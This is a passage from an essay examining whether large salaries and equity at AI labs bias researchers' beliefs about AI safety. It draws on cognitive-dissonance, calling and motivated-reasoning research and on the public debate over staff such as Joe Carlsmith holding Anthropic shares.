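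The people with the merit raise did not differ reliably from those with no raise. Those with the cost-of-living raise stayed longer on the last day than they had on the second, while the other two groups left earlier. This partly fits Deci's advice. But his explanation requires that the merit raise made people feel more controlled by their pay, and it didn't. Nothing else Boal and Cummings measured explained the difference.

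The study is weaker than its very small p-values suggest, because it used only six groups of 12, about two per treatment, and people who share a room tend to leave together. Boal and Cummings also judged that 14 of 24 earlier studies supported Deci, though many of these found the effect in behavior or attitudes but not both. Another workplace test, by Elsa Lopez in 1979, found no support. Pearce's volunteers are a further problem for the theory, because they should have enjoyed their work more than paid staff if pay spoils enjoyment.

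### Paid to say what one believes

A few experiments are more relevant to beliefs about AI than the ones on drawing and puzzles, because the researchers paid people to argue for opinions they already held. In 1975 Carl Benware and Deci had students who agreed with a message read it five times, supposedly to persuade others. Students who were paid $7.50 moved away from the position, relative to students who were paid nothing.

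Sivacek suspected that the money made people wonder what was wrong with the position. He asked 60 students who moderately favored decriminalizing marijuana to record a speech for it. Some got nothing and some got $5 from the experimenter. The others also got $5 for recording the speech, but they had overheard a colleague say that the money was left over from another project and that it was a nuisance to return. Half of each group then read arguments against decriminalization. Support could range from 6 to 42:

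| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, read counterarguments | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| $5, read counterarguments | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| $5 left over, read counterarguments | 28.8 | 29.4 |
| No payment, no counterarguments | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| $5, no counterarguments | 28.4 | 30.3 |
| $5 left over, no counterarguments | 26.9 | 27.4 |

Sivacek reported only one statistically significant decline, from 28.8 to 25.4, among students who had received $5 in the ordinary way and then read the other side. The students who received leftover money had just as good a reason for making the speech, so on Bem's theory they should have discounted their words too. Kiesler and Sakumura had found a similar pattern with payments of $1 and $5, which made no difference to opinions until people encountered a counterargument.

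With ten students in each group, this result is far from conclusive, and the difference between the unpaid and ordinarily paid students is significant only on a one-sided test. If the result holds up, pay may make a sincere researcher's conviction easier to dislodge with a good argument, which lab researchers hear from critics fairly often, though it may not lower that conviction when nobody is challenging it.

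### Working out one's own motives

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole model overjustification mathematically. They assume people differ in how much they care about doing good and about money, and want to look good to others or to themselves. When someone does a good deed for a reward, observers can't tell which motive was responsible. The reward therefore reduces the credit people get for the deed, sometimes by so much that fewer people do it.

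People remember what they did better than they remember why, so a person can be their own observer. This is Bem's idea in another form, but we can use the model to calculate how much an act should reveal.

Suppose a lab makes offers to 100 researchers, 50 of whom believe in its plans. At ordinary pay, 40 believers and 10 nonbelievers accept. A researcher who later recalls only having accepted can infer an 80% chance of being a believer, since 40 of the 50 who accepted were believers. If the lab instead offers a fortune, 45 believers and 30 nonbelievers accept, and the chance falls to 45 out of 75, or 60%. If the offer were so large that everyone accepted, accepting would be no evidence of belief, and the chance would be 50%.

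In the model itself the motives vary continuously. Call the reward *y*, the variation between people in their concern for the cause σ²ₐ, and the variation in their concern for money σ²ₘ. If the two concerns are unrelated and follow bell curves, and we ignore the wish to look good, then the share of a person's unexpected effort that an observer should put down to the cause is

σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + *y*²σ²ₘ).

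With both variations set at 1, the share is 100% with no reward, 50% when *y* is 1 and 10% when *y* is 3. If everyone cared equally about money, σ²ₘ would be zero and the reward wouldn't obscure anything, because observers could subtract its effect.

In the example with 100 researchers, the figure never falls below 50%, which is what a researcher would have guessed before considering the offer. Pay can cancel the evidence that an act provides, but it isn't evidence of disbelief. A fall in conviction below its starting point therefore needs another cause. The researcher may have been relying on earlier acts that now look different, or may, as Sivacek proposed, take the size of the offer as a sign that the work is dubious.

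Under this calculation, taking the job and volunteering to give a talk also differ as evidence of belief. Very high pay attracts people who don't believe in the lab, so working there becomes weak evidence of belief. But if staff can decline a talk without penalty, the salary gives doubters no extra reason to volunteer. Someone who reasons carefully should then learn as much about their own beliefs from having volunteered as a colleague on modest pay would.

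People may not reason that carefully, and their conclusions could depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person in an induced-compliance experiment inferred an inner motive, while those who concentrated on the situation inferred an outer one. A researcher might therefore become more convinced of what she said in a talk after watching a recording of it, but perhaps not after reading a newspaper article about lab salaries.

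Other people's suspicions may add to the effect. In the experiments reported in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier found that paying people to do good is more likely to backfire when they do it in public, because the money spoils the impression they make. Average pay at the largest labs is now public knowledge, so audiences can discount a researcher's sincerity even if the researcher doesn't.

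### A prediction about the sincere

Self-perception theory predicts that very high pay will weaken any conviction researchers draw from their own advocacy, even if they have always believed what they say. Dissonance theory predicts no such effect on sincere speakers, so studying them could distinguish the two theories. For researchers who doubt what they say, both theories predict that higher pay will shift their beliefs less toward the lab's position.

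The effect on sincere researchers is likely to be small. It should be largest for recent recruits whose only work in the field has been paid work at a lab, and whose pay visibly depends on promoting its products. It should be close to zero for someone who spent years on AI safety for little money before a lab made an offer. The two may be hard to tell apart in a survey, because a slightly less secure belief can produce the same answer until somebody argues against it.

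## Does a sense of mission outweigh the money?

Lab researchers have reasons other than money for defending their employer. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page that "the mission is what we're all here for", as Mills (2026) notes in *Scoop*, an Axios report on the company's job interviews. Broadly, the mission is to secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. A researcher who defends a doubtful release because she cares about this mission may not need her salary to explain what she did, so the predictions about pay might hardly apply to her.

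Some theories start from how people see themselves rather than from the reasons for a particular act, and they give pay a smaller or different role.

### Becoming one of the group

Organizational identification means defining oneself partly as a member of an organization. Ashforth and Mael, in *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989), describe it as a sense of oneness with a group, and expect it to be stronger when the group is distinctive and prestigious and when its members are very aware of rival groups. AI labs fit this description well, since they are famous and compete with a few rivals that their employees know well.

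If people adopt a lab's views because it is their lab, pay has no direct part in it, and they should do so whether they earn $200,000 or $5 million. *Work Orientations and Economics* (Nikolova, 2025) reviews a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton in which "insiders", who have taken on the firm's values, need less money to work hard than "outsiders" do. Firms therefore have a reason to turn outsiders into insiders. Anthropic's chief executive seems to take this sort of work seriously, judging by the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*.

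But belonging to a group is different from agreeing with it. Ashforth and Mael distinguished identification from internalization, which means adopting the group's values as one's own. Someone can say "we" about a lab and still think its release schedule is reckless. Ashforth and Mael write in *Back to the Future*, their retrospective 35 years later, that they would now give more weight to internalization and emotion. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) treats identification as including adherence to the community's beliefs, which makes belonging seem to lead to believing more automatically than it probably does. I expect identification to predict loyalty better than it predicts what someone thinks about a model's safety.

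### Protecting a good opinion of oneself

Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, proposed in the 1960s that dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with a person's view of himself as honest and competent. On this account, known as self-consistency, the Stanford students were troubled because they thought of themselves as decent people and had misled a stranger, and less because their statement that the task was fun contradicted their belief that it was dull. A student who saw himself as a habitual liar would therefore have had no dissonance to resolve.

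For a researcher who joined a lab to make AI safe, vouching for a model she doubts should be more threatening than it is for a colleague who sees the work as a job. Pay may also be a poor excuse, since "I misled people because I was very well paid" explains the act but is an uncomfortable thought for someone who wants to see herself as honest. If Aronson is right, very high pay might do little to keep the most idealistic staff from losing their doubts.

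Claude Steele argued in the 1980s that people mainly need to feel they are good and capable overall, and don't have to resolve every inconsistency. In a 1983 study by Steele and Thomas Liu, students who had written an essay against their own opinion did not change that opinion if they then filled in a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them. People who choose between two record albums they like about equally usually come to prefer the chosen one more strongly, but in a later experiment, science students who had put on a white lab coat did not. The coat presumably reminded them of something about themselves that they valued more than their taste in music.

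Self-affirmation theory suggests that a researcher can defend a release she has doubts about, then return to work she is proud of, without giving up those doubts.

In 1997 Hart Blanton and colleagues had students write against funding for facilities for disabled people, then gave them made-up feedback about their personalities. Students told they were creative changed their attitudes less, but those told they were compassionate changed them more. Praise for compassion seems to have made students more uncomfortable about having written an uncompassionate essay. By the same logic, reminding a researcher that she cares about safety could increase the pressure to believe that the model is safe, while reminding her that she is a good mathematician could relieve it.

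These were small experiments, similar in kind to the essay studies on choice, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses about lab staff than for making confident predictions.

### Zookeepers

Psychologists who study strong commitment to work often describe it as a calling, but they don't agree on what that means. Thompson and Bunderson (2018), in *Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter*, found 14 definitions in 84 articles. Some researchers emphasize passion and enjoyment, and others duty and a sense of being meant for the work.

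The best-known study, Bunderson and Thompson's *The call of the wild* (2009), began with interviews at an American zoo and continued with a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. According to Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping*, a summary of the paper, the survey covered 982 keepers and average pay in the occupation was $24,640 a year, although about four in five keepers had a college degree. Of the interviewees, 91% described the work as a calling.

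Keepers with a stronger calling found their work more meaningful and identified more with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, time and comfort for it. In a press release from BYU, his university, Thompson called the negative relationship between calling and salary "significant" and "persistent".

Insufficient justification could produce this result. A graduate who cleans enclosures for very little money needs some explanation for staying, and "I was born to do this" provides one. But Thompson suggested that managers may pay workers with a calling less because they know these workers won't quit. People with a strong calling may also be the only ones willing to take the worst-paid jobs. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

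Zookeepers with a strong calling held their zoo to a higher standard, and when they disagreed with management they felt what Thompson described as moral outrage. Their calling was to the animals, and the zoo was a means of serving them. A researcher with a calling to make AI safe might similarly be among the hardest people to convince that a rushed release is fine.

Allen's master's thesis at the University of Texas at Brownsville, *The Struggle Itself Toward the Heights Is Enough*, later found a moderate relationship between calling and moral duty among zookeepers, but no significant relationship between calling and meaningfulness. With only 30 questionnaires, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so the second result is weak evidence against the larger survey.

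A calling can also affect people's factual beliefs. Thompson and Bunderson's review describes a 2012 study by Shoshana Dobrow and Jennifer Tosti-Kharas, in which music students with a strong calling judged their talent less accurately and were less willing to listen to discouraging career advice. These students had a motive to believe that they were good enough to continue. Researchers who feel called to build AI safely have a similar motive to believe that someone can build it safely. So a calling may make people critical of how their employer does the work but reluctant to conclude that they shouldn't be doing it at all.

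### Biologists who could publish

Zookeepers are badly paid whatever they believe, so we can't learn much from them about how people trade money against purpose. The economist Scott Stern studied this trade-off among scientists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (a 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2004). He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral fellowships and had more than one job offer. The sample contained 166 offers to 66 people.

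Stern found no relationship between salary and permission to publish when he compared all the offers together. But the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way, which can hide a trade-off. When he compared offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publication paid about a quarter less.

The estimate has limited support. Complete salary data covered 123 offers, and the result depends on the dozen or so that didn't allow publication. Among jobs outside universities, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. Stern also observed what employers offered, and a low offer doesn't show that anyone accepted it. Still, employers have little reason to make offers that nobody would accept, and jobs with stronger incentives to publish also paid less.

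Stern's method matters for the labs as much as the result does. If the most able researchers get both the highest pay and the jobs with the most appealing missions, a survey would find that the best-paid staff believe most in their work. It could find this even if higher pay reduced a given person's conviction.

Not everyone will accept lower wages for meaningful work, either. Nikolova cites studies in which some people demanded higher wages for it. A taste for publishing is also fairly narrow. A biologist may accept less money to publish simply because she wants other biologists to know her name.

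### When a calling makes people rich

No known study has given people with a calling very large amounts of money and then measured what they believed. The closest findings are mixed. Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling tended to earn less, but Thompson and Bunderson also cite a 2013 study by Ryan Duffy and Kelsey Autin in which people with higher incomes were more likely to be living out a calling. Feeling free to choose one's career accounted for part of that relationship. Perhaps many people would like to follow a calling, and those with money can afford to.

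Wanting money and having a calling are also less opposed than they sound. In Dutch survey data that Nikolova describes, seeing work as a way to earn a living and seeing it as a calling were only moderately correlated, at 0.39 in one analysis and 0.30 in another. A researcher may have joined for both reasons and may not know which mattered more.

A standard survey question about calling is whether people would continue their current work unpaid if they were financially independent. The question is hypothetical for most workers. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports an estimate that Anthropic's listing left 598 employees other than the founders, about one in nine of the staff, with more than $100 million each. Once these employees can sell their shares, they will be able to answer the question by what they do.

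Staying at a lab wouldn't prove that a researcher believes in the mission, even if they didn't need the salary. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* lists other attractions of the work, including computing power, influence over what gets built and the chance to reshape the world economy. A researcher could stay for any of these without having confidence in the lab's safety plans.

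The experiment by Kiesler and Sakumura suggests that high pay might also make it easier to argue someone out of a calling. A researcher with a fortune in shares has to wonder whether they do the work for the money, which the zookeepers never had to do.

### Two effects that pull apart

According to dissonance theory, a sense of mission should affect belief in two opposite ways. Someone who joins a lab out of conviction is likely to feel that he chose the work freely, and if free choice increases dissonance, he should be more likely to come to believe what he says on the lab's behalf. But the mission also gives him a reason to say it, which reduces the dissonance and therefore the need to change his mind.

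The ratio D / (D + C) has no term for choice, but a simple way to add one is to multiply the ratio by felt choice, *f*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If mission adds *M* to the reasons for speaking and raises felt choice from *f*₀ to *f*₁, the pressure to believe changes from

*f*₀ × D / (D + C) to *f*₁ × D / (D + C + *M*).

The pressure increases only if *f*₁/*f*₀ is greater than 1 + *M* / (D + C). With invented figures, let D be 10, *M* be 10 and *f*₀ be 0.6, and compare a researcher with few outside reasons (C = 10) to one with many (C = 90):

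| | No mission | Mission as a reason only | Mission also raises felt choice to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C = 90 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.08 |

Felt choice has to rise by half to cancel the effect of the extra reason when C is 10, but only by a tenth when C is 90, because one more reason makes little difference to someone who already has plenty. So if a large salary counts as a reason for speaking, mission is more likely to increase belief change among the highly paid, though their belief change starts very low. If the salary doesn't count, the first row applies to everyone.

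This calculation assumes that a sense of mission makes people feel freer, which isn't obvious. Thompson and Bunderson report that people who feel free in their career choices are more likely to be living out a calling, but in that finding the freedom precedes the calling. A calling can also feel like compulsion. In 1967 the psychologist Abraham Maslow compared a calling that comes from outside the person to a fire that has to be put out. A researcher who thinks that careless people will build dangerous AI unless careful people get there first may sincerely say that she had no choice about joining a lab.

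It also assumes that a feeling of free choice matters. If that feeling matters as little as the replication by Vaidis and colleagues suggests, the first effect of mission mostly disappears.

The assumption that a good purpose works as a justification has somewhat better support. Freedman's random-number experiment fits it, since people liked the task less when the project seemed important. In 1965 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to eat fried grasshoppers. Those who ate them for an unpleasant experimenter came to like them more than those who ate them for a pleasant one, who could tell themselves they were doing a nice man a favor. These studies were also small, and they measured liking rather than belief. Overall, though, the evidence slightly favors the view that a sense of mission helps researchers keep their private doubts.

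### What the mission is a reason for

Whether that holds for a particular researcher depends on how she thinks her statement affects the mission. Suppose she plays down a model's risks to legislators because she fears that a ban would leave the field to less careful companies. She can tell herself that she did it for safety, so the mission adds to C. If she plays down the same risks to help the sales team, the mission adds to D, because she has acted against it. This second case is close to the situation Aronson had in mind, and she should be under more pressure than a colleague who never cared about safety.

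Labs whose strategy is to build powerful AI in order to make it safe give their staff an unusually flexible justification. Sales pay for research, research keeps the lab at the frontier, and being at the frontier gives it influence over how others behave. A researcher who accepts this reasoning can connect almost any company statement to the mission. (The reasoning may also be correct. That it is convenient doesn't make it false.)

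Using the mission this way has a drawback, because it only works for someone who believes that the lab serves the mission. A researcher may keep her doubts about one model by relying more heavily on the belief that the lab is good for the world. If she would need to give up that broader belief to object or resign, her doubts about the model may have little effect on what she does.

### Hiring people who already believe

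A lab can also end up full of believers by hiring people who already believed in its mission. In 2025 Amodei criticized Meta for trying to buy researchers' alignment with its mission, which he said could not be bought. He also mentioned "selection effects" and asked whether Meta was getting the most enthusiastic people, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Mills reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Amodei had questioned whether newer recruits were joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Critics quickly pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

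Nikolova describes a 2005 model by the economist Anthony Heyes in which employers can't tell who has a vocation, so they use low wages to keep out people without one. A lab that uses multimillion-dollar packages to compete for researchers can't screen them this way and has to find another.

Mills reports that every Anthropic candidate has an interview about culture with a specially nominated employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. One person wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

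Suppose that 300 of 1,000 equally able applicants believe in the mission, and that 90% of believers and 40% of the rest pass the interview. That leaves 270 believers and 280 others, so about 49% of the people the lab might hire are believers, compared with 30% of those who applied. A later survey would find more belief inside the lab than among similar researchers elsewhere, even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

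If candidates learn what to say and 70% of the nonbelievers pass, the share of believers falls to about 36%. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, though not necessarily for this part of the process. The effect of selection can also fade. Nikolova cites a seven-year study of amateur musicians in which callings weakened, even among those who started with strong ones. If the same happens at labs, staff could lose conviction for years while outsiders still see them as unusually committed.

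The interview is also an occasion for self-persuasion, and in one respect it resembles the $20 condition at Stanford more closely than a conference talk does. A candidate who falsely claims to care about the mission has an obvious reason to do so, since his answer may decide whether he gets a job worth millions. Dissonance theory predicts that he still won't care afterward. Incentive theory predicts that he will come to care if he prepares hard, because he will have spent days thinking up good reasons to.

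Once recruits have accepted the job, their pay no longer depends on what they say about their motives. Fore reports that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. At a conference in 2024, he described asking for a written list of reasons. He says he wants rivals to copy the practice, but writing the list may also affect the recruits themselves. It goes to people who know them, it is hard to take back, and they apparently get nothing extra for writing it.

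A recruit who came mostly for the money but writes that he came for the safety policy has very little outside justification for the claim. If insufficient justification affects beliefs anywhere in a lab career, it is likely to do so here. For recruits who did come for the policy, writing this contradicts nothing they believe, so dissonance theory predicts no change in their beliefs.

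## Does owning shares push belief the other way?

High pay might keep researchers from talking themselves into their employer's position, but it might not make them impartial. Researchers who own shares have a stake in whether the lab is doing well, so they would presumably like to believe that it is. The Stanford students who got $20 had no such stake in whether the tasks were fun.

Even an engineer who never speaks in public can have this motive. The same pay package could therefore weaken self-persuasion, because it explains why someone spoke, and still bias their judgment in the lab's favor.

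Shares give people a direct motive to believe the company will make money, which isn't the same as believing it is safe. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful may find it both frightening and a good investment. But shareholders also have reasons to hope the models are safe, because a serious safety problem could delay a release or bring regulation that lowers the share price, and few people like to think they are getting rich by doing harm.

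### Choosing to feel safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens built an economic model of this kind of belief in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that people have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who choose to be irrational.

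Their example is a dangerous industry. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), which summarizes the model, explains that higher wages attract workers, who know the risk when they sign up. Working in fear is unpleasant, so they have a reason to decide that the job is safe. When safety equipment well worth its price later becomes available, workers who have convinced themselves that there is no danger won't buy it.

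Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100,000, an expected cost of $1,000 a year. Being afraid during the first year is as bad as losing $900. In the second year, $400 buys equipment that prevents all accidents.

| | Faces the facts | Decides the job is safe | Decides it is safe, but the law requires the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
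| Year 1: expected accidents | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Year 1: fear | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| Year 2: equipment | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| Year 2: expected accidents | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,300 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

A worker who decides that the job is safe avoids fear that is as bad as losing $900. The belief costs the worker a net $600 in the second year, because the worker goes without $400 equipment that would have prevented $1,000 in accidents. The worker therefore gains from self-deception. If the fear were only as bad as losing $300, the worker would do better to face the facts.

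Workers would take the job only if the extra pay covered the lower of the first two totals, so the employer must pay at least $2,000 more over two years than a safe job would. If workers couldn't fool themselves, the figure would be $2,300, so their self-deception saves the employer money. Once they are convinced the job is safe, they also stop asking for extra pay for the risk. A law requiring the safety equipment would lower the premium to $1,400, which Akerlof and Dickens saw as an argument for safety regulation.

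The size of the wage doesn't affect the choice of belief. A worker gets the same pay whether frightened or calm, so doubling it changes neither the fear nor the harm from wrongly believing the job is safe. Pay draws people into the job, but their reason to believe it is safe comes from doing the work. On this model, two researchers who do the same work for very different salaries should be equally tempted to think it harmless.

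### Do people in dangerous jobs think they are safe?

In *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005) describe studies of construction workers and of railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars. Both groups underestimated the risks of their routine tasks, but construction workers overestimated the risks of tasks they rarely did, and shunters overestimated the risks of tasks with a dangerous reputation. The underestimates could come from self-deception, but they could just as well come from habit, since people stop noticing dangers they meet every day.

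But Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier evidence that people in riskier industries do perceive more risk. In a survey of 496 workers described in Econlib's *Job Safety*, only 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, and the proportion rose with the injury rate. So a lab researcher might think the risks from AI are considerable and still underestimate them.

The evidence on wages is also mixed. Seabury and colleagues report that jobs with a higher risk of death seem to pay more, but that studies disagree about jobs with a higher risk of injury. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, disputes the idea that workers are paid more for taking on danger.

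### Who pays for the mistake?

The model needs changing to fit an AI lab. A worker who skips the safety equipment is the one who gets hurt, but if a researcher wrongly believes that an AI system is safe, nearly all the harm falls on other people. One researcher's opinion also seldom decides whether the lab releases the system. For both reasons, a researcher risks very little by holding a comforting belief.

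Suppose that seeing the danger clearly would make a researcher as unhappy as losing $50,000 a year. Suppose it would also make him press harder for precautions, which would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 100,000. If he counts only his own life, at $10 million, his expected loss from looking away is just $100. If he cares enough about other people to count the disaster as 1,000 times worse, that loss is $100,000, and he would do better to look. A real sense of mission could therefore protect his judgment, although it would probably also make the fear worse.

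Guy Mayraz's model in *Priors and Desires* is more useful for comparing salaries with shares. In this model, people's beliefs depend partly on what they stand to gain. Call the payoff *b* if a hoped-for outcome happens and *a* if it doesn't. The odds a person gives to the outcome are the unbiased odds multiplied by

e^(ψ(*b* − *a*)),

where ψ measures how optimistic the person is. A raise that arrives whatever happens adds the same amount to *a* and *b*, so it changes nothing. Shares increase the difference between them.

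Suppose the unbiased chance that a lab's plan works is 50% and ψ is 0.1 per million dollars (another invented figure). A researcher on a fixed cash salary puts the chance at 50%. One who would be $2 million richer if the plan worked puts it at 55%, and one who would be $10 million richer puts it at 73%. In the model, choices also reinforce themselves, because someone who accepts shares comes to think success more likely, which makes accepting them look wiser.

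In Mayraz's model, unlike Akerlof and Dickens's, what people stand to lose by being wrong doesn't affect their beliefs. If he is right, the seriousness of a safety decision won't by itself make researchers more objective about it. In an experiment he reported in 2011, people predicted wheat prices from charts. Everyone earned a bonus for accuracy, but some would also earn more if the price ended high, and others if it ended low. The first group predicted higher prices than the second, and a bigger accuracy bonus did not reduce the bias.

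### Voters with something to invest

In these models, stakes change beliefs because people want good news. An experiment in Israel suggests that stakes can also change beliefs in another way. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned financial assets to voters before the March 2015 election and tracked how they voted.

Of the 1,345 Jewish Israelis who took part, 1,036 were offered assets worth about $50 or $100. Some got holdings that tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and others got vouchers to invest. They could trade part of their holdings each week for up to seven weeks. The researchers sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate surveys that participants did not connect with the investing.

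Jha and Shayo found that the assets lowered the vote share of parties skeptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36%, and raised the share of parties that supported talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25%. Voting intentions still differed a year later.

Self-interest does not seem to explain the shift. Share prices in the region tend to rise when peace looks more likely, but people whose holdings Jha and Shayo had closed out before the election shifted at least as much as the rest. They also report that $100 in assets had only a slightly larger effect than $50, and the difference could easily be chance. The assets did not change people's mood either. But participants came to expect larger gains for the Israeli economy from a peace agreement and followed financial news more closely, so they seem to have started looking at the conflict as investors do.

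Self-interest explains little here, because one vote can't move a share price. Comparing stakes of $50 and $100 also doesn't show that size is irrelevant at tens of millions of dollars. Still, the experiment is good evidence that owning an asset can change political opinions without anyone making an argument. If lab shares work the same way, selling them won't necessarily undo the effect. But lab researchers already think about their company all day, so owning shares may increase their attention less than it did for the Israeli voters.

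### Two sides of a lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied stakes more directly in the 1990s. They gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver, and assigned one student to each side. The students divided real money according to the settlement they reached, and lost some of it to legal costs if they took too long. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess.

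Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, although both had read the same case materials. In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the case and guessing. Their guesses were much closer together, and 6% of their pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their side from the start. Having a stake apparently changed how people read the evidence, and that is hard to reverse.

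This test doesn't isolate the effect of owning something, because the students also knew they would have to argue for their side. A lab researcher who holds shares and gives talks is in the same position. In other jobs, the two influences are easier to separate. A contractor paid cash to present a model has a reason for speaking but little stake in the company, while an engineer with shares and no public role has only the stake.

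Other experiments have found no bias when people stood to gain. Kai Barron (2021) gave people simple clues, of known reliability, about which of two outcomes was true, where one outcome would earn them more money. They did not give more weight to good news than to bad. In 2024 Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that people were worse at recognizing patterns that meant they would get an electric shock or lose money, but that this wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns concerned gains. The wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was ambiguous. Paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could improve their answers.

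Researchers who think of their shares as money they already have might experience a fall in the price as a loss, which would make them more prone to wishful thinking than people hoping for a bonus. The question of whether a future model will be safe is also far more ambiguous than Barron's question, and much more like the one in the lawsuit. Some bias among shareholders at labs is therefore fairly likely, though the evidence doesn't show how large it is.

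### Joe Carlsmith's decision

This became a public argument about one person's job in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith of the Stanford experiment) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

Carlsmith wrote that this technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he expected Anthropic to do more good than harm. A leading lab can study the most advanced models, set an example for the industry and show the public evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He also argued that a safety-focused person could do good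 even at a company that was harmful overall, depending on what their own work added.

He listed several ways the job could distort his views. For example, he would be surrounded by like-minded colleagues, and relying on the salary and shares would make him less inclined to push for anything commercially harmful. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. One commenter, Greg Colbourn, thought the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

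Adam Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares, since someone who helps evaluate Claude's character might stand to lose a lot of money if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe. Scholl had already made the general case in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. Nearly all lab staff, including those who decide whether models are safe to release, get much of their pay in shares that would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning about unsafe models has a financial reason not to.

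Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and said it was worst for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He could donate it, and he valued the freedom and security it would give him and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

### Less pay, or the same pay in cash?

Carlsmith objected that paying safety staff much less than their colleagues would make safety work less attractive. Many strong researchers care somewhat about safety but also about money, and they might choose to make models more capable instead. This is a good objection to asking safety staff to give up their shares for nothing in return. It doesn't apply to Scholl's proposal to replace the shares with cash, which Carlsmith treated as a separate option.

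A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* suggested that labs pay staff in shares because they don't have enough cash. Others replied that a successful company can sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds.

Another argument for shares is that they can make a warning more persuasive. An employee who says "This will cost me money too, but we have to stop" may convince colleagues more easily than someone with nothing to lose. This probably works only inside the company. Outsiders often suspect that even talk of extinction is good for business, so they can't easily tell which statements go against the speaker's interests. The argument also assumes that the employee will notice the danger, which the bias may prevent.

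Scholl had raised the same issue in 2024 with Holden Karnofsky, who was about to work on AI policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky replied under his post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that his wife had no immediate plan to give up all her shares, and that this was her decision. He thought selling them would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife runs. He added that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

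That is better evidence than a claim to feel unbiased, because other people can compare his recommendations with his financial interests. But it doesn't rule out bias. Owning shares might lead someone to call for a short halt instead of a long one, and either would lower the share price.

### "A tiny tiny fraction"

Drake Thomas, who works on training models at Anthropic and owns shares in it, gave Scholl a different answer. Thomas doubted that the shares had much effect on decisions at all, and offered several reasons:

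- Thomas had found it easy to pledge half of the shares to charity.
- Thomas doesn't notice the shares mattering when arguing inside Anthropic for something commercially costly, and can't remember ever having thought about them then.
- Someone whose decisions depended on the value of their shares would put far more effort into reducing their taxes.
- Social and professional surroundings distort people's views far more. Even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco matters perhaps ten times as much.

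A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not having thought about the money is weak evidence that it had no effect. Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to worry about this and did not claim to be unbiased. Thomas admitted to biases from colleagues and friends, a secure high-status job, fear of being wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being an insider, but felt sure the shares were "a tiny tiny fraction" of the problem.

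Thomas acknowledged that the pledge doesn't remove the stake, because someone who plans to give shares away still wants them to be valuable. But Thomas argued that this adds little, since colleagues plan to give far more to similar causes, and anyone who cares about those causes already wants Anthropic to succeed. That may be true, but it makes the stake look larger, because the researcher also wants the colleagues' shares to be valuable. Giving may ease a researcher's discomfort about being rich while leaving a strong charitable motive to believe in the company.

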